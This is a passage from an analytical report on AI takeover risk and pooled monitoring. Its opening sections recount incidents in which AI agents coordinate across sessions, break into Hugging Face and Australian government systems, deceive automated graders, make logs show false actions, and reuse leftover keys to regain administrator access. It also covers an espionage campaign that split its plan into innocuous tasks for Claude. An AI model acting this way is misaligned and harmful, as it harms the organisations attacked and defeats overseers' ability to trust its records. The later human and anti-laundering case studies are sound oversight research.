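Cotra later wrote that, compared with incidents six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", according to Mother Jones. The incident is strong evidence for one premise of the takeover argument, that agents can coordinate. The agents found a channel that nobody had provided for the purpose, recruited members and organised work across hundreds of separate sessions. It is no longer reasonable to assume that trying to separate agents will keep them from cooperating.

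It is weaker evidence for the other premises. All the agents belonged to one company, used a shared store and faced similar tests. The two models that attacked Hugging Face came from the same developer. Agents at different firms would have to find a common channel and a reason to use it. The agents were also pursuing a passing score, not power over people. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the automated graders but little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

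The tests also ran without many of the safeguards in OpenAI's products. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with the software and instructions it uses for customers, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by more than 99%. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks an agent's actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the sessions tested. These results are preliminary and come from the company whose models caused the incident. The reviewer checks only actions that need elevated permissions, so it might never examine an ordinary order.

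One later episode shows that agents can build on each other's work without any contact. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. Ending the earlier sessions had not removed the keys or code. Firms whose agents share a code library or a file store could have the same problem, because a later agent may use whatever earlier ones left there.

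### Which organizations noticed

Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

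OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face after an alert on 19 July about unusual activity in its own systems. Among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, it found Hugging Face credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's own investigation had found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. For several days, each company had held part of the evidence, but neither could identify the culprit until they compared records. The evidence was distinctive because the agents had broken in. If the agents had only placed ordinary orders, there would have been no stolen credentials to match.

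OpenAI then searched its older records for other cases. Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that the company had notified more than 100 organizations by 26 September. OpenAI sends a notice if a model bypassed an organization's security controls without authorization or affected the availability of its services, and also when it is unsure. A notice therefore does not mean that an agent obtained private information. The review covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses about 7,000 specialised processors, and costs more than half a million dollars a day. Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026) says that the Hugging Face attack remains the most severe case OpenAI has found.

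The total does not show how many of these organizations had already noticed something, but at least one apparently had not. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament to describe an agent's break-in to a Medicare statistics service on 19 June. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, and agency staff did not see it until the following afternoon. The published timeline shows no action by the agency in the 83 days between the breach and the email.

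The developer's notice was also incomplete. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials. But its public statement later that month listed credentials among what the agent had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An organization that detects nothing itself has to depend on the developer's investigation, and the findings may still change.

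In two of the other Australian cases, it is hard to say where permission ended. A model used a New South Wales agency's public crime map, which supplied the credentials for requests. The agency's system returned internal settings and logs as well as information about the website. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key for a health reporting system, and OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. A system's owner cannot easily spot a broken rule if the system grants the request and nobody has decided whether it should.

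Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) describes how Transluce, an outside laboratory, searched the public records of a free service that scans web addresses. Agents had apparently sent tens of thousands of queries through the service to get around access restrictions. In those records, Transluce found attempts to probe a university library in New Mexico, a US data site and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It linked two of the three to a group of agents that OpenAI had already confirmed were its own.

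Each site had received only a few probes, and Transluce found no evidence that any had succeeded. At the Australian institute, a firewall blocked the agents' first attempts, and they then fetched the public file from another of the institute's servers. A firewall can block a request without anyone at the organization learning that an AI agent sent it, or that the same group had tried elsewhere. The scanning service's records were more informative because they covered many destinations, but they were incomplete. Users with accounts could keep their scans private, and an agent had tried to register an account.

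### What the logs could show

An investigation would be difficult even with complete access to one company's records. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They used about $400,000 worth of AI processing to analyse this material, mostly with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. According to Mother Jones, they wrote in their report that a manual analysis in the available time was "completely infeasible". They did not notice the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

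The transcripts were not fully reliable either. At least 96 contained clear signs that agents had experimented with making their records show one action while they carried out another. The investigators found only small tests of this but could not rule out larger ones. OpenAI's report appears to conflict with these findings, since it says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two reports may be referring to different records.

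Unreliable records are a problem even when every action is authorized, because the calculations about pooled monitoring assume that each firm reports its agents' activity correctly. A bank or supplier can provide an independent record of a payment or order, but a firm may have no outside record of the messages that led its agent to act.

### A plan in harmless-looking pieces

The agents at OpenAI organized themselves, but people directed the agents in the operation described in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude against about 30 organizations and succeeded in a small number of cases. The group told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company and divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.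 Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each campaign.

The case shows that an operator can hide the purpose of a plan from the model that carries it out. It also supports Shen and colleagues' suggestion that their teams scored lower on ethics because agents with only part of a task may not consider its wider effect. But the group controlled the agents itself, and the organizations it attacked had not authorized any of the agents' actions. To cause the kind of combined harm this report covers, an operator would have to get many firms' own agents to do the work within their permissions.

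Anthropic, rather than one of the targets, reported detecting the campaign in September 2025. It then closed the group's accounts and notified affected organizations. A model developer can see tasks aimed at many targets if it can connect the accounts that request them. This would be harder if the operator spread the work among several developers' models. The requests would also look more ordinary if they came from the agents of 30 unrelated customers, each doing a normal job for its own firm.

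### Petrol prices in Germany

The best field evidence that permitted actions can combine across firms comes from simpler software than AI agents. Pricing programs became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, and each owner could legally use one to set prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the effect on the stations' profit margins in the working paper *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020).

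The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software or when, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how a station priced its fuel, such as how often it changed prices and how quickly it responded to rivals. Stations that buy such software may differ from those that do not, for example because they expect business to improve. To allow for this, the researchers predicted whether a station would adopt the software from how widely its brand had adopted it.

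Average margins rose by about 9% after stations adopted the software, but only where they had local competitors. The results were clearest in markets with two stations, where margins did not rise if only one adopted the software but rose by about 28% if both did. For a station earning 8 cents a litre, that would be just over 2 cents more.

These comparisons help rule out the harmless explanation that the software raised margins just by predicting demand better. If it had, margins should also have risen at stations without competitors and at stations whose competitor had not adopted it. Margins also took about a year to start rising after both stations had adopted the software, and Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other. The stations did not need an agreement for this to happen, and the study found no evidence of one.

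But the researchers could not observe the pricing programs, so they could not confirm what the programs had learned. They also could not tell whether competing stations used the same supplier. The software only set prices. It did not plan varied tasks, write to strangers or choose tools, so it was not an agent in the sense that matters for a takeover. The study shows that permitted automated decisions at separate firms can harm customers, and that the harm depends on what both firms do, but it provides no evidence about whether more capable agents would seek power.

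### The case nobody has confirmed

There is no publicly confirmed case of authorized actions by AI agents at separate firms combining to cause serious harm. The Hugging Face attack involved coordinated agents, but they worked for one company and broke into another. The espionage group split its plan into pieces but ran the agents itself. The German stations were at separate firms and acted within the rules, but they used much simpler software.

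This absence is some evidence that large, obvious cases have not happened, but it is weak evidence about smaller ones because most investigations begin with a broken rule. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. An agent that bought parts for its firm, within its budget and as instructed, would not belong on that list even if thousands of similar purchases caused a shortage.

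Assad and colleagues could study the petrol market because German stations must report price changes to a national register. To look for a similar effect among purchasing agents, researchers would need orders from many competing firms, the date each firm began using agents, and the models those agents ran on. They would also need a comparison with firms where people still placed the orders.

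## Human cases in which permitted transactions added up to harm

There is no confirmed case among AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from people. In five well-documented cases between 1972 and 2024, serious harm resulted mostly from sales, trades, withdrawals or code changes that the organizations involved had allowed. Investigators later had contracts, trading records or public messages to work from, so it is possible to say who could have seen how the transactions added up, and when. These cases are famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often permitted transactions add up to harm. Deception also contributed to the harm in some of them.

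### Six grain exporters and one buyer

In July and August 1972 the Soviet grain-trading agency, Exportkhleb, bought more than 400 million bushels of American wheat for about $700 million. *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia*, an inquiry by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists six sellers: Continental Grain (196.6 million bushels), Louis Dreyfus (82.7 million), Cargill (73.5 million), Cook Industries (33.1 million), Bunge (22.0 million) and Garnac (20.2 million). The sales were legal, and the US government supported them with credit and an export subsidy. Exporters did not have to report foreign sales to anyone.

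The exporters routinely kept their sales secret from each other. In testimony printed in the House Committee on Agriculture's *Sale of Wheat to Russia* (1972), Cargill's chief negotiator, W. B. Saunders, explained that an exporter who has sold grain it does not yet own must not let competitors know. He also said that when the buyers first met Cargill, on 1 July, they asked about corn and mentioned barley, but not wheat. Cargill then lost touch with them for nine days. On 10 July they asked for wheat, and the two sides reached a verbal agreement that evening. Saunders thought they had finished buying, but on 31 July they came back for more. Cargill asked them to commit to a maximum for their purchases from the United States. They refused, but Cargill sold them a second million tons the next day.

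GAO found good evidence that the exporters did not know the total. A firm that expected a huge purchase would have bought wheat beforehand, while it was cheap. Five exporters showed GAO their records, but Louis Dreyfus refused. On 4 July, the five had together sold 6.5 million bushels more hard winter wheat than they had bought. They therefore had to buy as prices rose, and their results on the Soviet sales ranged from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents.

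Much of the cost fell on taxpayers. The Department of Agriculture paid exporters roughly the difference between the domestic price and an export target of about $1.63 a bushel. As exporters bought wheat to fill their contracts, the price at the ports rose from $1.68 on 3 July to $2.12 on 24 August, and the subsidy rose from 5 cents to 38. Other buyers worried about their own supplies and also made large purchases. The department had budgeted $67 million for wheat subsidies that year and paid about $316 million, roughly half of it on sales to other countries.

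The effect on food prices is harder to measure. The price of wheat almost tripled in the year to August 1973, and many critics blamed the Soviet deal. In *The Russian Wheat Deal*, Luttrell (1973) argued that they were judging with hindsight. In mid-August 1972, traders who knew about large Soviet purchases agreed to pay $1.85 a bushel for wheat to be delivered the following May, when the price turned out to be $2.71. Poor harvests abroad, a sharp fall in Peruvian production of fish meal for animal feed, and changes in exchange rates had all pushed prices up by then. The sales clearly added to the increase, but nobody can attribute all of it to them.

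The Department of Agriculture already had information that could have alerted the officials who ran the subsidy, but they did not receive it. Large grain traders filed reports on their futures contracts and a weekly statement of their grain positions with the Commodity Exchange Authority, which was part of the department. The responsible assistant secretary told GAO that he had only recently discovered these reports, and he began receiving the data in about July 1973, a year too late. He and the head of the authority objected that the reports did not separate exports from domestic business and that a weekly report could come too late. GAO accepted these limitations but concluded that comparing the reports properly would still have alerted the department sooner.

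The news came out partly by chance. In the first of four *Washington Star* articles on the deal, Fialka reported that it broke in August after a trade publication received strange telephone calls from a "John Smith", who claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit. Senior officials insisted they had not known the size of the purchases until the buying was over. In late August the department asked the major exporters how much they had sold to the Soviet Union. Because there were so few sellers, it could have learned the total weeks earlier by asking them.

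### The export sales reports

Congress ordered a reporting system in August 1973, and exporters began filing weekly reports that October. According to a Department of Agriculture fact sheet (USDA, 2019), about 500 exporters now make around 1,800 entries a week, covering the quantity, type and destination of their sales. For wheat and several other crops, an exporter that sells 100,000 tons or more to one destination in a day must report those sales by 3 p.m. on the next business day. The department publishes a summary the following morning.

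Under that rule, Cargill's first contract, signed on Wednesday 12 July, would have become public by Friday 14 July. The other exporters would have learned of a million-ton sale more than two weeks before the buyers returned for their second round. The system also addresses the exporters' reason for secrecy, because the department keeps each firm's reports confidential and publishes only totals.

GAO's *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues* (1978) found that exporters' sales reports were not accurate or complete enough and did not give effective early warning. Decades later, USA Rice's *USDA to Step Up Enforcement of Export Sales Reporting* (2018) described a long-standing gap between the reported sales and the Census Bureau's export figures. An exporter who knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $25,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Comparing the reports with a second source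 helped expose the gap, and a system for AI agents would need a similar independent check.

### Archegos and its banks

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a private firm that invested the wealth of its founder, Bill Hwang. It used total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client any gain on a share and the client pays the bank any loss, plus a fee. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so the client can profit from a large holding without appearing as a shareholder. Archegos held swaps on the same few companies with several prime brokers, the bank departments that lend to large investors. *Leverage and derivatives*, by Bouveret and Haferkorn, explains that repeating similar positions let the firm build very large exposures that its banks, other investors and regulators did not know about. Family offices were exempt from the reporting rules for funds.

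When several of the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos could not pay. The banks sold the shares they held against the swaps, which drove prices down further. On 26 March, two of the stocks dropped more than 27%, according to LK Shields' *Leverage and derivatives*. Agence Europe's *Data from regulatory reporting helps identify risks in derivatives markets* (2022) puts total losses at more than $10 billion. Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion of that.

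The other banks' positions mattered because all the banks had to sell at once. Suppose the market can absorb a million shares of a company a day without the price moving much. A bank that holds five million needs five days to sell them. If six banks each hold five million, selling them all takes 30 days, and each bank has a strong reason to sell before the others. A bank that knows only about its own five million will expect a small loss.

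Competition between the banks made each of them less safe. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), the work of a committee of its directors, describes how Archegos asked in 2019 for lower margins, the money a client deposits to cover possible losses. Archegos pointed out that another prime broker required less, and Credit Suisse cut its standard margin on the swaps from an average of about 20% to 7.5%. On a $100 million position, that left $7.5 million to cover a loss that could reach $27 million in a single day. The margin also stayed fixed in dollars, so if the shares doubled in value, it would cover only 3.75% of the position.

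The directors' committee's findings suggest that seeing the total across banks might not have prevented the losses. Archegos repeatedly exceeded Credit Suisse's own risk limits, and some employees raised concerns. The bank had a contractual right to demand more margin but did not use it, apparently for fear of losing the client. The committee concluded that the staff responsible had all the information they needed to understand the danger, but it was judging the bank's own share of the risk. Proof that other banks held the same shares might have given a cautious employee a better argument, or managers might have ignored it as they ignored other warnings.

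Regulators had data on part of Archegos' total positions. European rules require banks to report derivatives to central databases, and Bouveret and Haferkorn, writing for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), used these reports to reconstruct Archegos' positions with EU banks. The build-up was visible in the data about two months before the collapse, but they did this analysis afterwards. *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, an article on Risk.net, reports that bank risk officers doubted the data would prevent a repeat, since only supervisors could see a client's positions across banks. The data was also split between jurisdictions. The UK regulator, the PRA, notes that Credit Suisse oversaw its Archegos swaps from the United States but booked them in UK companies, and the UK had left the EU by the time of the collapse.

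A bank had agreed to each swap, but Archegos got some of those agreements dishonestly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in 2022 that the firm had misled its banks about the size and concentration of its positions, and in July 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation. The banks had asked some of the right questions but could not independently check the answers.

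Since November 2021, dealers have had to report swaps of this kind to databases that the SEC can use. Congress had called for these reports in 2010, but they began about eight months after Archegos collapsed. The SEC also proposed that advisers to large hedge funds report extraordinary losses and similar events within one business day, but its final rule in 2023 allowed them 72 hours and generally does not apply to family offices such as Archegos. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a paper by the derivatives trade body ISDA, notes that some regulators still doubted they could see the exposures in their markets, despite detailed reporting rules.

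### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of securities and wanted to raise new capital. The next day its customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March, which would have brought total withdrawals to more than four-fifths of its deposits at the end of 2022. Regulators closed the bank that morning. Washington Mutual's customers withdrew less than $20 billion over more than a week before it failed in 2008.

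Every customer was entitled to withdraw its money, and doing so was sensible. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published by vice chair Michael Barr in April 2023, reports that about 94% of the deposits were uninsured, because most of the money was in accounts above the $250,000 limit. Many customers were young technology companies with the same investors. Some investment firms advised their companies to move their money, and founders warned one another by email, group chat and social media. Nobody needed permission to send these messages. Together with the bank's announcement, they helped turn a general worry into withdrawals on the same day, much as one early rioter can set off others in Granovetter's threshold model.

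The bank could see the total as it grew, but by then it could do little. Its long-term securities had lost value as interest rates rose, and it had not prepared to borrow enough against them in an emergency. The weakness was visible much earlier in the bank's published accounts, which disclosed the unrealized losses. Barr's review also counted 31 open supervisory findings on the bank's safety and soundness, about three times as many as at comparable banks. Supervisors had known about many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

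Publishing a running total of withdrawals would probably have made the run worse, since each customer would have seen more clearly that others were leaving. Instead, on 12 March, the government removed the reason to leave by guaranteeing all deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which had also failed.

No reporting system like the grain reports followed directly. The main record comes from later official inquiries, including Barr's review. In July 2024 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, asked for comments on whether banks should report more about who their depositors are. With such data, supervisors could see that a bank depends on a few closely connected customers and act before a run starts.

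### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, took almost five months to publish their full account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

According to that account, at 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its existing investments against a fall. Its program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

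This created a feedback loop no firm had intended. If traders exchange 50,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to 9% sells 4,500 in the next. If the trading firms then pass contracts back and forth until the volume doubles, the program sells 9,000, even though there are no more genuine buyers. The fund's whole order took about 20 minutes. An earlier order of similar size, which took account of price and time as well as volume, had taken more than five hours.

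The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds at 2:45:28 p.m., and futures prices then began to recover. The disturbance had already spread to individual shares, which many automated traders had stopped trading. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below the shares' prices moments earlier, some at a penny or at $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

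CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on the mutual fund and pointed out that the fund's order made up less than 9% of trading while it was active. In 2015, US prosecutors charged another participant, Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, with illegally placing large orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but it remains unclear how much he contributed to the crash. The 2010 investigators had explained how ordinary orders combined but had missed Sarao, who was trying to move the market.

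Investigators' difficulty in assembling records of the 2010 crash strengthened the case for the Consolidated Audit Trail. The SEC adopted the rule for it in 2012, and firms began reporting in 2020. It follows each order for shares or options from the customer through every change to its execution or cancellation. Firms report by the next morning, so the trail helps investigators reconstruct a crash but cannot stop one. It also leaves out futures, where the 2010 crash began. The exchanges separately introduced automatic limits on how far a share price can move in a few minutes, which provide protection during a crash.

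### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a free program for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, did most of the work. In late 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. In 2022 the project's public mailing list received complaints under other names that Collin was too slow and should hand over some control. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more responsibility and eventually the right to change the code and publish new versions.

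From then on, Jia Tan's changes were authorized, although Jia Tan had obtained Collin's permission under false pretences. Versions published in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could have given its owner control of many computers that accept remote logins. Accounts with no known history also urged Linux distributors to adopt the new version. The distributors accepted an update from a recognized maintainer, which is how they normally receive software.

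Reviewers could read the mailing list and the public code history, which showed a tired volunteer, impatient users and a helpful colleague, all common in such projects. The visible code changes did not reveal the full backdoor. The complaints came from people with little or no other public activity, but nobody had the job of checking whether those people were real. Most observers now believe that one person or group controlled all the accounts, but nobody has publicly established who it was.

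Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while testing database software. He noticed that remote logins on his machine were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual, and he traced the delay to XZ Utils. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told users the same day to go back to an earlier version. The backdoor had by then reached mainly test versions of Linux, but it might have spread much further if it had not slowed logins noticeably.

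The discovery helped other projects recognize similar pressure. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports widely used web software, and the Open Source Security Foundation described a series of emails, sent under different names, that asked OpenJS to give new people control of one of its projects. OpenJS had refused, and it also recognized a similar pattern at two projects outside the foundation. In this small example of pooled monitoring, organizations compared messages that each might otherwise have dismissed as a nuisance. The lasting record of the XZ case is the public code history, the mailing list, and timelines that volunteers compiled from them. No regulator created a system for reporting attempts to take over software projects.

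### Where seeing the total would have helped

The grain purchases, the Archegos positions and the XZ backdoor each had a single planner. No single planner directed the bank run or the flash crash, although some investors urged others to withdraw their money and one trader was placing false orders.

| Case | Planner | Who could have seen the total | Would seeing it have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
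| Grain, 1972 | The buyer | The Department of Agriculture, by asking six exporters | Probably, since officials had weeks to cut the subsidy |
| Archegos, 2021 | The client | Supervisors, in part, from derivatives reports | Only if the banks had then demanded more margin |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | None | The bank, on the day | No, and showing it to customers could have sped up the run |
| Flash crash, 2010 | None | Exchanges, each for its own market | No, because people had only minutes to react |
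| XZ Utils, 2021–2024 | Whoever controlled the accounts | Anyone reading the public messages and code, though not the full backdoor | No, without evidence of who was behind the accounts |

Knowing the total would have helped most in the grain case because the harm built up slowly and could simply be added up. The sellers had a reason to change their prices once they knew the total, and the government could change the subsidy. The total in the Archegos case was also a simple sum, but the banks most able to act were earning fees from the client, and a monitor is of little use if it reports to somebody who does not want to act.

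Automatic limits interrupted the flash crash as it happened, which a report could not have done. They work without anyone identifying a planner or explaining the pattern, so they also suit harms that nobody intended. They are less suitable for slow harms, because a monthly rise in orders may never look abnormal enough to trigger one.

The XZ case suggests that adding up actions is sometimes the wrong approach. A few messages and code changes were enough, so no total would have looked unusual. The important questions were whether the people behind the messages were independent and whether the published program did only what its users expected. Better evidence of identity would have helped answer the first question, and testing the finished software would have helped answer the second. But an attacker who had patiently built up a genuine identity might have passed any identity check.

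### How AI agents differ

The most obvious difference between these cases and ones involving AI agents is the number of actors. Six exporters sold the wheat, and a handful of banks held most of the Archegos swaps, so a regulator could telephone all of them in an afternoon. Agents at thousands of firms could produce the same total in orders too small for anyone to remember. A group of purchasing agents could generate the grain reports' 1,800 weekly entries in an ordinary morning. News of the Soviet purchases came out within weeks, whereas Archegos concealed the size of its positions for longer. It is unclear how long agents could keep such a secret, since they would not talk about it with colleagues but may leave more detailed records.

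Some kinds of harm also leave more time to respond than others. Shipping the Soviet wheat took until the following summer, so weekly reports would still have been useful. Agents could place such orders much faster, but officials might still have time to stop deliveries. Payments and code changes may take effect too quickly to stop. The bank run took about two days and the flash crash a few minutes, with people and fairly simple programs making the decisions.

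The participants in these cases did not share a model, as AI agents may. The grain exporters competed with one another, employed different staff and reached their own conclusions about Soviet demand. In the flash crash, trading firms used different programs that reacted to the same prices. Agents built on one model could cause something like the grain shortage without a single buyer like Exportkhleb arranging the purchases. But the model's developer might be able to correct the behaviour at every firm, which nobody could do with six independent exporters.

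The comparison is weakest on motive. The Soviet buyers wanted cheap wheat, Hwang wanted his positions to grow, and the bank's customers wanted to keep their money. Investigators could ask who had gained and check people's claims against their actions, as GAO did when it used the exporters' wheat positions to test whether they had known about the deal in advance. Many of the remedies also relied on motives. A guarantee calms depositors because they fear losing money, and the threat of prison encourages exporters to report. If agents shared a hidden aim, their firms might not profit from it, and nobody would know what guarantee or penalty would change the agents' behaviour.

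## Trials of shared monitoring in finance

Money laundering control is the most developed attempt to find harm spread over many institutions. Launderers hide the criminal origin of money by moving it through transactions that may each look ordinary, often across several banks and countries. Most governments require banks to watch for this and report what they find to a national authority, so investigators have decades of cases to learn from. Banks and central banks have recently tested whether pooling data helps them detect more laundering. These trials are the nearest thing to a test of pooled monitoring for AI agents, although most used artificial data.

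### Splitting a deposit to avoid a report

A US bank must report any cash transaction above $10,000 to the government. Someone with $45,000 from drug sales could avoid the report by depositing $9,000 at each of five banks. Investigators call this structuring, or smurfing when several people make the deposits. Lowering the threshold would not stop it, because with a $5,000 threshold the same person could make ten deposits of $4,500.

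In 1986 Congress therefore made the splitting itself an offence, punishable by up to five years in prison. The offence covers deposits at one bank or several, but it depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because the shop takes that much in a week commits no crime. Small deposits are weak evidence of purpose, and US tax officials once seized accounts on suspicion alone. An innocent owner could spend $20,000 or more on legal proceedings to recover the money. After press reports in 2014, the tax service said it would concentrate on cases closer to its main priorities.

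People also split purchases to get around legal limits. Methamphetamine makers in the US used to send buyers from shop to shop for cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of the drug, and each buyer stayed within the limit at every shop. A law against splitting could apply to an outside operator who divided an order among many firms' agents in much the same way, but not to agents that all ordered early because they had read the same news, since none of them would have meant to avoid a limit.

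### Reports that reach one office

A bank that suspects structuring must file a suspicious activity report, even if every deposit is below $10,000. Each country has a financial intelligence unit that collects these reports, and it can connect a name that appears in reports from several banks. But the unit receives reports only about customers whom a bank already finds suspicious. If all five banks consider their $9,000 deposits normal, the unit receives no reports. The earlier calculations showed the same weakness in a shared monitor that receives only a yes-or-no alarm from each firm.

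Fear of penalties also leads banks to report too much and to drop customers who seem risky, according to *Project Aurora* (2023), a study by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. An estimated 90–95% of the alerts that bank staff investigate are false. Criminals launder an estimated $2 trillion to $5 trillion a year, and authorities seize less than 1% of it.

### Aurora and the effect of better software

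For Aurora, researchers generated two months of payments among 155,250 artificial people and companies, who used 29 financial institutions in six countries. They added smurfing and a second kind of laundering, in which money fans out from one account through layers of other accounts before coming back together. They then compared fixed rules, which many banks use, with four machine-learning models. They tried each method on data from single institutions, from whole countries and from all six countries together.

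With data from a single institution, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, while machine-learning models found more than twice as many. The best model, a graph neural network that analyses the links between payments directly, found about 80% when given data from all six countries. Switching from rules to machine learning therefore raised detection from 25% to above 50% without any sharing, and pooling data added less than 30 percentage points.

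Pooling did more to reduce false alarms. For every 1,000 that the rules produce, most of the models trained on labelled examples would produce about 600 using a single institution's data and about 250 using data pooled nationally. Replacing the rules with these models removes about 400 false alarms, and national pooling removes about 350 more.

The researchers next tested ways to protect customers' privacy. They had hoped to run the analysis entirely on encrypted data, but the encrypted files were too large for their computers, so they encrypted account identities and added random noise to the transaction data instead. In two of the arrangements, participants also trained a common model without sharing transactions across borders.

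| Arrangement | Launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rules at each institution | up to 25% | (baseline) |
| Machine learning at each institution, nothing shared | over 50% | about 40% |
| Each country pools protected data | about 60% | close to 80% |
| All six countries pool protected data | about 75% | about 80% |
| Each country pools, and the countries train a common model | about 70% | over 75% |
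| Institutions train a common model and pool no transactions | slightly below 70% | about 40% |

*Approximate results from Aurora. The second row had no privacy protection.*

In the last arrangement, training together seems to have helped institutions find more launderers, but false alarms fell by about as much as when each institution used machine learning on its own. The gain in detection is also uncertain, because BIS elsewhere says this arrangement found twice as many launderers as the rules did, which would be only about 50% of them.

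The artificial data also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Every institution used the same format and no field was missing. The laundering patterns stayed the same over time, and no scheme lasted longer than 14 days. BIS recommends real-world pilots that run alongside banks' existing systems.

### Hertha and the effect of pooling alone

*Project Hertha*, a later project by BIS and the Bank of England, gives a cleaner measure of what sharing adds. Its main comparison gave every party the same type of model and let each flag 1% of accounts. The artificial data covered one year, 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. The researchers created 2,000 laundering schemes from ten types that experts helped design.

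The banks knew a lot about their own customers but could not see other banks' accounts. The operator of the payment system saw payments between all the banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, with codes in place of names. When the banks and the operator worked together, the operator gave each account a risk score, and each bank's model learned from past investigations when to rely on that score.

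| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to the model | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New to the model | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

*Share of illicit accounts that each party identified in Hertha.*

Sharing raised detection by five percentage points, which BIS reports as a 12% improvement. For new types of scheme, the improvement was 26%. The number of flagged accounts stayed the same, so each extra illicit account found meant one fewer false alarm. If 1% of a million accounts were illicit, the proportion in Hertha's training data, there would be 10,000 illicit accounts and 10,000 flags. Banks alone would correctly flag 4,400 accounts and wrongly flag 5,600. With the operator's scores, they would correctly flag 4,900 and wrongly flag 5,100.

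This average benefit is much smaller than the one in Aurora's headline figures, and BIS itself calls it material but small. The benefit varied widely between schemes. Sharing helped most with schemes that used many accounts at many banks, and for some of these it doubled a combined measure of accuracy. It helped least when a scheme used few accounts or mixed bank payments with cash. If agents at many firms each caused a small part of a harm, the case would probably resemble the schemes spread across many banks.

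When the payment system and the banks each worked alone, the payment system did worse, although it had data on the whole network. The banks' knowledge of their customers was more useful than a view of every payment. A monitor of agents' orders could have the same difficulty, because its data might show that many firms were buying a component but not which of them had run out of stock.

Training on labelled examples of past cases improved detection more than anything else Hertha measured. Using payment data alone, a model trained this way found 39% of illicit accounts. A model that looked for unusual activity found 6%, and between 92% and 95% of the accounts it flagged were innocent. Labelled examples helped even with schemes the trained model had never seen, where it found 31% of illicit accounts and the other model found 5%.

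An operator can also choose how many false alarms to accept. When the payment system flagged only its 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of the flags were false, but that share rose to 73% when it flagged enough accounts to find about half of the illicit ones.

### Learning from other banks' cases

Banks can use federated learning to learn from one another's cases without exchanging customer records. Every bank starts with the same model, adjusts it to fit its own data and sends only the adjustments to a central server. The server averages them and sends out an updated model, and the banks repeat the process. For example, if three banks' adjustments would raise the risk score for night-time payments by 3, 5 and 2 points, the server would raise it by 3.3 points for everyone.

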